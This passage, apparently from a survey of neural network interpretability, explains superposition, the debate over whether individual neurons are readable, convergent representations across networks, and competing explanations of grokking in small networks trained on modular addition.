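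Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in a network small enough to understand completely (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). The input x is a list of n features, each of which is usually zero. The network has to squeeze them into a shorter list of m numbers and then recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

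Suppose a network has to store two features, x₁ and x₂, in one number. It can set h = x₁ − x₂ and read off the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.7 and both answers are right, but if x₂ is 0.4, then h is 0.3 and both are wrong. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in one input in 400. If the network used h only for x₁, it would get x₂ wrong whenever x₂ was present, which is one input in 20.

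Overlap is worthwhile when features are rare but not when they are common. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features using two numbers. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks have much more room for overlap because directions in high-dimensional spaces barely interfere. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03.

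If the hypothesis is right, a network is hard to interpret neuron by neuron. Features may share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, and many other pairings would have worked almost as well. The shared-parts argument still holds, because a later layer can reuse a direction that runs across many neurons, but researchers have to find that direction first. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to InceptionV1's early layers. The method split some polysemantic neurons into clearer features and found curve detectors at angles that no single neuron covered.

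A neuron may be puzzling for reasons other than superposition. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network's concepts need not be ones people already have. For example, a researcher who knew little thermodynamics could look at a direction that tracks entropy and see only unrelated examples.

### Rereading the evidence for superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and that neurons are mostly readable as they are. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and with it withdraws much of what he had helped to establish.

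Feature visualisation searches for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, but ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appear in the synthetic images whether or not the neuron responds to them. Gao Yunyi (高允毅, 2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team changed the method when studying the cat and car neuron. They constrained the search to follow the activations of real images, and they looked at what lowers the neuron's activation as well as what raises it. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat raise it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. This suggests that the neuron detects a V shape. As in the comment about entropy, the concept was unfamiliar, but here it turned out to be simple.

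Gao offers a new interpretation of the car circuit, in which the "dog" neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera head-on. In this account, the car signal passes through them, picks up the information that the car is facing forward, and goes on to both car and dog circuits. Cammarata adds that superposition would require a later neuron to recover the supposed hidden combination, and none does. *Zoom In* showed no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of none published since.

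The late layers of the original InceptionV1 were largely hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with later engineering changes meant to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks' neurons represented broader concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

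Gao describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, and one, for curves and rings, replaced ten curve detectors for different angles. This result is less decisive than it looks, because the toy model predicts overlap only for rare features, and curves are common in photographs. The smaller versions of the whole network are a better test, because rare things such as fireboats are represented in the late layers, where space is limited.

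Cammarata explains odd-looking neurons by recursive generalization, his term for a process in which a developing neuron repeatedly extends what it detects to related features. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy" and later came to detect "diy" as well. Eventually it also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step was small, but anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find, they too had extended to related features.

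The two accounts of why things share a neuron have different implications for how a network generalises to inputs near the edge of its training data. If things share a neuron because they are related, what later layers have learned about one carries over to the others, often correctly, whereas if they share it only because they rarely occur together, anything that carries over is interference. Cammarata's evidence favours the first account for the vision models he retrained. The curve detectors found by the sparse autoencoder are harder to reconcile with that account, since they suggest that combinations of neurons represent something that individual neurons do not. Gao finds that sparse autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than neurons do, but this concerns how clean the features are and doesn't account for the additional curve detectors.

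### Neurons in language models

Researchers found the neurons of language models even harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. His own project at OpenAI that year could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

His new estimate, from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, is much higher. It concerns neuron poles rather than neurons. In most current language models, a neuron computes

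a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where x is the neuron's input, g and u are two sets of weights, and SiLU is a smoothed version of the ReLU. The neuron then adds a times an output vector w to the model's running total. Since a can be positive or negative, the neuron can push in two opposite directions, and each sign is a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained.

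Cammarata warns against relying on these figures, because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but occurred just before the word "boat", which the analysis missed because it covered only the preceding text.

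Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a fuller study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every step. Loss rose by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on the strong activations. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct computational roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

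Finally, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and test it. Given only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This figure overstates the quality of the descriptions, because the other passages were random text and a vague description would often be enough. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, which is hard to do with a wrong description. Tigges and colleagues still concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

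Some of the confusion about neurons may come from studying what activates a neuron and ignoring its effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. These inputs have little else in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model state a fact wrongly usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented things related to the fact. Facts may therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

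### Objections and replies

The essay drew criticism as soon as it appeared, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects several responses. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the result is not a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

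The November study partly answers Potts, because it supports the hunch with measurements. It does less to answer Hilton. A neuron's label describes what the neuron responds to or adds, but explaining an answer also requires knowing how thousands of these contributions fit together. Researchers can therefore label 90% of neurons and still explain only a tiny fraction of the network's answers.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts the contributions by measuring how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token, with the 2.9% rise in loss as the limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which is consistent with Goodfire's account. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of models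 without mixture-of-experts layers; the smallest increase was 1.4 times, in Granite.

The group also re-examined Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had not counted one sub-network that is always switched on. When it is included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a better choice of neurons reduces this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, and an ordinary clustering method made them look almost as selective. These results are good reasons to doubt that big models are simple, but they don't show that individual neurons are hard to read. inneratom-ai has not yet reported on a direct test of the 90% figure.

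A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on unusual text, which is where an explanation would be worth having. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection, the most important one for the question of generalisation. It proposes testing descriptions on patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, strange tokens known to disrupt models, and attempts to get round safety training. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The text that agents wrote to excite particular neurons is a step towards such tests because it went beyond anything in the corpus, but it tests the descriptions only where the neurons fire hardest.

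### Whether different networks learn the same features

If features come from the structure of the data, networks that start from different random weights should learn similar features. As examples, *Zoom In* reported curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, which are image classifiers with different designs. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had compared networks more systematically in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained several copies of one network from different starting points and paired up the neurons whose activations rose and fell together. Some features, but not all, turned up in every copy.

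Matching single neurons is a strict test, because two networks could hold the same information in different combinations of neurons. Most later work therefore compares distances, and counts two networks' representations as similar if the same inputs are close together in both. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues took each input's nearest neighbours in one network and counted how many were also its nearest neighbours in another. Among 78 image models, the more capable ones had more neighbours in common. Better language models also had more neighbours in common with image models, when the image models were given pictures and the language models were given their captions. Huh and colleagues suggested that networks are converging on a shared model of the world, though the best match between language and vision scored only about 0.16 out of 1.

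In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the size of networks can inflate scores of how similar their representations are. A common measure, centred kernel alignment, builds a table for each network of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the tables. Suppose two networks produce p random numbers for every input, independently of each other. Each input is still far more similar to itself than to any other, so the tables agree along the diagonal, and the score is about p/(p + n) for n inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.5 when p is 1,000 and 0.91 when p is 10,000.

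Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the real similarity score with scores obtained after shuffling one network's inputs, when any remaining similarity had to be due to chance. Most of the apparent convergence on measures of overall shape then disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, even between vision and language, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Networks therefore seem to learn something in common, but less than a shared model of the world.

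Attri and Guth found that their networks largely agreed on new images after training on true labels and disagreed after training on random labels. However, agreement doesn't prove that the networks are right, since both could learn the same shortcut, such as recognising ships by the water around them.

### Why training finds circuits

Reading a circuit off the weights explains how a network gets from pixels to "car", but not why training built that circuit when the same network could have memorised the answers. An interpretable result also isn't enough to show that the network learned what the result describes, since researchers have reported interpretable-looking findings even in untrained networks.

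The random hierarchy model partly explains how gradient descent can find the parts, since each part correlates with the label on its own. Recursive generalization describes a later stage, in which a detector extends to neighbouring cases, and the gradient of the ReLU suggests one reason why it would. The gradient for a ReLU neuron's incoming weights is zero on any input that leaves the neuron inactive, so each example can change the incoming weights only of neurons that already respond to it. For example, a neuron that detects "iy" is active on "diy" and can adapt to it. Detectors would therefore normally grow in small steps. But the same argument applies to a network that is memorising, whose neurons could spread from one stored example to the next in the same way.

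The difference between the two cases must come from how the circuit and the stored answers compete during training. Nobody can follow that competition from start to finish in InceptionV1 or Qwen, because these networks have too many circuits and most of them are only partly understood. Researchers have had more success with tiny networks trained on modular addition, where they can identify the whole algorithm.

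## Grokking as a case where the mechanism can be read from the weights

Networks trained on modular addition often grok, generalising long after they have fitted their training data. Such a network first relies on memorised answers and later uses a general procedure. Researchers have read that procedure from the weights of some networks, so they can study how it replaces the memorised answers.

### The first experiments

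Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered the effect while training transformers to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, combine ordinary layers with attention, which copies information between positions in the input in proportions that depend on the input. Theirs had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

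The division table has 9,312 entries, and Power and colleagues trained on half of them. Training accuracy was close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly improved for the first 100,000 steps, and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. This delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. On a table of permutations, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, each 1% cut in the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised the training entries, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

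Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, improved generalisation the most. It more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with some explanations of grokking.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a weight decay of 1. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, each a single step on all the training pairs.

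The network had learned to represent numbers as angles. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the score peaks at the right answer.
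4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, one unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, so 3 becomes 154.3° and 5 becomes 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.975. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and a sine of −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle that represents 1. The scores for all seven answers are as follows.

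| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but the margin can be tiny. With a modulus of 113, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. Answers that score almost the same at one frequency usually score very differently at another, so adding the scores across frequencies separates them better. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four other networks, trained from different random initial weights, each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

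This procedure works on new pairs because the network uses the same angle for a number in every pair. Each number occurs in 225 of the 12,769 pairs, and about 68 of those are in the training set. Once the network has used those 68 to place the number at the right angle, that angle also gives the right answer in the other 157. The wheel detector in an image classifier helps with new images in the same way.

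### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

Much of the algorithm is visible in the weights. A Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, shows that the network's initial representations of the numbers contain only six strong frequencies, five of which the later layers use. The weights that turn the 512 hidden units into output scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The attention and the hidden layer compute the products in step 2. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a formula that multiplies waves of a single frequency.

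To test whether the network used these patterns or only produced them as by-products, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five lowered the test loss by 70%. Blocking the ten directions from the hidden layer to the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those ten directions halved the full network's loss.

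This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the car detector in InceptionV1. The five-frequency formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores, and the researchers could check it against every possible input. The rest of the output appears to be mostly noise, since removing it improves the network's performance. For other small transformers, researchers have turned explanations of this kind into formal proofs.

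### Three phases behind the jump

Nanda and colleagues then applied the same ablations to earlier versions of the network. They called the resulting losses progress measures because these losses change gradually while test accuracy jumps. The restricted loss is measured with only the five key frequencies left in the output, so it falls as the general procedure develops. The excluded loss is measured on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing five hardly affects a network that relies on memorisation, but it greatly increases the loss of one that relies on the general procedure.

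| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually moved from memorised answers to the general procedure, but this learning was not apparent from the training and test loss alone. Test accuracy stayed low because the memorised part still added wrong scores on new pairs. It jumped when weight decay removed that part, well after most of the procedure was in place. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Even when the weight on the one useful feature is close to its correct value, leftover weight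 on irrelevant features can delay accurate predictions.

Researchers can calculate the progress measures only if they know which frequencies the finished network uses. The measures therefore explain a jump after it has happened, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when it would come.

### A second algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that a small change to a network can change the algorithm it learns. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Standard transformers usually learned the procedure above, which the researchers called the Clock. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network still placed the numbers on circles but learned a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

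The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between a and b on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the circle into slices. This method needs absolute values instead of products, and ReLU units can compute those easily, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The resulting score is

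|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the right answer scores 0.62 instead of 1, and for 1 + 4 it scores only 0.22. When a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is so close to the centre that the lines are hard to tell apart.

The fixed-attention network had this weakness. It answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly using one circle and 91.4% using three, while the standard network reached 100% with three. For each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of the attention and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. Strong attention led networks to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to do so.

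Both algorithms rely on representing the numbers as circles, which many networks may not do. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments had circular representations, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not determine how those networks add. Two networks can therefore answer every question correctly and still work differently, so an explanation confirmed in one network needs to be checked in others, even nearly identical ones.

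### Why the generalising circuit wins

Both the memorised answers and the general procedure fit the training data, so something other than training accuracy must favour the procedure. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this factor is the size of the weights. These networks train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they give the right answer. The softmax function computes the probabilities by exponentiating the output scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The right answer's probability never quite reaches 1, so a network with perfect training accuracy can always reduce its loss by scaling up its scores. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay opposes.

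A circuit is more efficient, in their terms, if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Grokking then needs three things.

- The training data allow both a memorising circuit and a generalising one.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit develops more slowly.

Training first builds the memorising circuit because it develops faster. As the generalising circuit appears, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening it and shrinking the memorising one. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training controlled only how strongly each one contributed. The simulation reproduced grokking, but the test loss never fell if the generalising table was less efficient, and there was no delay if both tables developed at the same speed.

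The efficiency of a memorising circuit depends on the amount of data. Each example added to the training set is another answer to store, which takes more weight. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer to the new example, so the weight it needs stays constant. Memorising a handful of examples takes less weight than the general procedure, so there must be a number of examples at which the two circuits need the same weight, called the critical dataset size. To take invented numbers, if the general procedure needs 1,000 units of weight and each memorised answer needs half a unit, the critical size is 2,000 examples. The strength of weight decay does not change the critical size, because it affects both circuits alike.

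This is a preference for simplicity, measured by the size of the weights. It also meets the standard set by the random-label experiment. With random labels there is no general procedure to find, so the network memorises the labels however large the dataset is.

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on addition modulo 113. They measured how much weight memorising needs for a given score by training networks on random labels, and how much the generalising procedure needs by using networks whose outputs came almost entirely from its trigonometric terms. As predicted, the weight needed rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks and stayed constant in the others. But the amounts varied a lot between runs, and the most efficient memorising circuits needed less weight than some of the generalising ones.

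The next two predictions concerned a new effect, ungrokking. The researchers trained a network on all the pairs, so that it learned the general procedure, and then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed from near 100% to near zero, and this threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay. The collapse is striking because the general procedure still answered all the remaining examples correctly. It also differs from the forgetting often seen when networks train on new material, because the researchers only removed examples.

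The last prediction was that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six settled at an intermediate test accuracy long after they had fitted the training data, and one of these reached 83%.

One of Nanda and colleagues' results fits this account less well. With a modulus of 53, their networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5. They suggested that stronger weight decay is needed to remove a small memorising circuit. In Varma and colleagues' theory, weight decay affects only the speed of the change, so the networks with a weight decay of 1 may just have needed more training.

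The theory's main weakness is that it depends on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker bias towards efficient circuits.

### Rival accounts

An earlier account attributes the delay to the norm, or overall size, of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted the loss against the weight norm. Training loss was low for any norm above a certain level, but test loss was low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data at once, but it generalises only after its norm has shrunk into that range. By changing the size of the initial weights, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

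In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found a counterexample in a two-layer network trained to add modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm was rising. In their view, the network first fits the training data lazily, with the features it has at the start, and generalises only once it has learned better ones. Large initial weights make training lazy, but so does a large multiplier on the output, so they could test this explanation separately from the one based on weight norm. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, reducing this multiplier was enough to remove the delay in generalisation.

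The process can be followed in detail on a simpler task, where the label is the square of one combination of the inputs. The network's initial features are much better suited to linear functions, so it first fits a linear function, which raises the test loss. Its weights turn towards the combination that determines the label only later. The delay appears when the initial features suit the task badly, training starts lazily, and there is enough data to learn the right features but not so much that training and test loss fall together. Networks whose initial features suited the task worse could end up with a lower test loss, because they had to learn new ones.

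Grokking therefore does not require the weight norm to fall, but when there is weight decay, the falling norm can still control the timing. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects the two accounts. In its analysis, training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one through solutions that fit the data equally well. Weight decay can start this drift or speed it up. If only weight decay drives the drift, the delay should be inversely proportional to the learning rate and to the strength of the decay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives this relationship for linear models and observes it in modular addition. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), the delay also grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms of the memorising and generalising solutions.

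These are mostly correlations, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says the causal role of the weight norm is still unclear. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers held the norm at a fixed value during training. The delay grew exponentially as they held the norm further above its usual value at grokking. This relationship did not hold in every setting they tried. It seems to require a network in which a single norm determines the scale of the outputs, and in such networks the norm appears to be a cause of the delay.

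*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) uses numerical error to explain why many networks fail to grok without weight decay. After a network has fitted every training example, the easiest way to reduce the cross-entropy loss is to scale up all the scores, which leaves every answer unchanged. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right score is about 16 higher than all the others, the other terms in the softmax are lost to rounding, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the example no longer pushes the right score up. If this happens to enough examples, the network stops improving before it generalises.

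Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. On addition modulo 113, with 40% of the pairs and no weight decay, a network that had been stuck at chance level grokked, even though its weights grew substantially. They also removed the part of each gradient step that only scales the weights up or down, and a transformer then learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps without overfitting first. Larger training sets postpone the numerical failure, which may be why Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay when training on half of the pairs, while Nanda and colleagues did not when training on 30%.

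Prieto and colleagues removed an obstacle to generalisation, but that does not explain why training tends towards a general procedure. Circuit efficiency offers a reason, and the best evidence for it is ungrokking, in which a network that already has good features loses them when it is trained further on fewer examples. Neither lazy training nor numerical error explains this loss. Varma and colleagues do not explain why the generalising circuit develops slowly, but lazy training does. The accounts are therefore largely compatible, and a given network's delay may have several causes.

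None of these explanations covers every case, as grokking in recursive feature machines showed. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in Gaussian processes and linear regression, and induced it on algorithmic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs. Memorising may be easy in all these cases. Prieto and colleagues made it harder by giving each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own input position, and training and test accuracy then rose together.

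### Grokking in larger and different models

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) gave such a model pictures of two letters, which stood for numbers modulo 23, and trained it to draw the letter for their sum. They trained on 90% of the pairs, and kept a + b and b + a in the same split so that the model could not solve a test pair by reversing a training pair. When each letter always had the same picture, the model grokked. Its attention layer represented the letters by waves of four frequencies, and the next layer contained the products that the trigonometric identities require.

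With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the model did its arithmetic early in the denoising process and refined the picture afterwards. The researchers located the boundary between these stages by giving the model a wrong answer with varying amounts of noise and checking whether it could still correct the answer. A measure of how concentrated the model's activity was in a few frequencies predicted the point after which it could not (R² = 0.84). The same kind of algorithm thus appears in a model with a very different output and training objective. But the task is still modular addition, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other tasks.

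Language models are a harder test, since they normally train on most of their text only once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten stages in the training of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low, and measured generalisation by benchmark scores after a brief fine-tuning. The whole model did not grok at a single moment, but when they matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off. Over the same period, the routes that different texts took through the model's experts became more alike.

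The evidence that this is grokking is weak. A low loss on a text does not necessarily mean that the model has memorised it, because the loss can be low before the model has trained on that text, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so the grouping itself accounts for part of any jump in accuracy at that time. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add that the fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of the effect comes from the original training, and that there was no held-out set to compare with the training data.

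Muckatira and colleagues compared how language models learn grammar on familiar and unfamiliar phrases. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They separated the pairs whose key phrase occurred word for word in the training text from the rest. For five of the six grammatical rules that met their criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases first. Random splits of the same size rarely produced a lag this long. Exposure to a phrase was therefore associated with earlier success, but familiar phrases may also contain more common words and be easier for that reason. The models had also seen other examples of the same rules, so success on the familiar phrases does not show memorisation.

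Large language models probably don't have a dramatic delay between fitting their training data and generalising. Even in modular arithmetic, grokking depends on the settings. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds that the range of model sizes that grok consistently shrinks as the modulus grows. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with new random examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, but with only 700 examples the network grokked. Language model training is closer to using new examples at every step, because the model sees most of the text only once. Varma and colleagues also point out that modular addition has one family of circuits that is efficient but slow to learn and another that is inefficient but fast to learn, with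 nothing in between. Language involves many skills, whose circuits probably cover a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, so the changes would overlap and the total loss would look smooth.

General procedures could still replace memorised answers in a large model without a visible jump in test performance. Detecting this would require measures like restricted and excluded loss for each skill. Researchers were able to define those measures for addition only because they already knew the algorithm.

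## Rules, stored facts and heuristics in large models

Networks trained on modular addition generalise once a general algorithm replaces their memorised answers. This account can't be complete for language models, because many of the answers they need don't follow from any rule. A model can use a rule to form "jumped" from "jump", but it has to store "went" as the past tense of "go", just as it has to store the capital of France. A large model therefore needs both general rules and memorised answers in the same weights. The rules it learns may also be much less tidy than the algorithm for modular addition.

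### Examples stored as features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found a simple description of how a network represents a memorised example. They used the toy model from research on superposition. The inputs had 10,000 features, each absent 99.9% of the time, and the network had to compress them into two numbers, so each input became a point on a plane. Earlier work on this model had used unlimited data, but they trained it on a fixed set of T examples.

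When the number of training examples, T, was small, the points for the examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, while the directions for the features had no obvious pattern. The network represented each example as if it were a feature. With many thousands of examples, five features formed a pentagon and the network represented almost none of the others. At intermediate values of T, the test loss rose to a peak before it fell, which is double descent caused by adding data.

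Adam Jermyn, who replicated the experiment for the same publication, tested what determines the switch to real features. It depended on how often each feature had appeared, and about ten times was enough. Stronger weight decay did not change the point at which the switch occurred. Jermyn also trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network stored that example alongside four real features, in place of the usual fifth.

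These findings refine the account based on algorithms, because memorised examples and general features can compete for the same space. A network can memorise an example that recurs often enough and still keep the rest of what it has learned. Henighan and colleagues expect this theory to be too simple for real networks, and its exact numbers are uncertain. Jermyn's networks needed about 20,000 examples to learn the real features, while the original networks needed about 5,000, and nobody found out why.

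### How much a model can memorise

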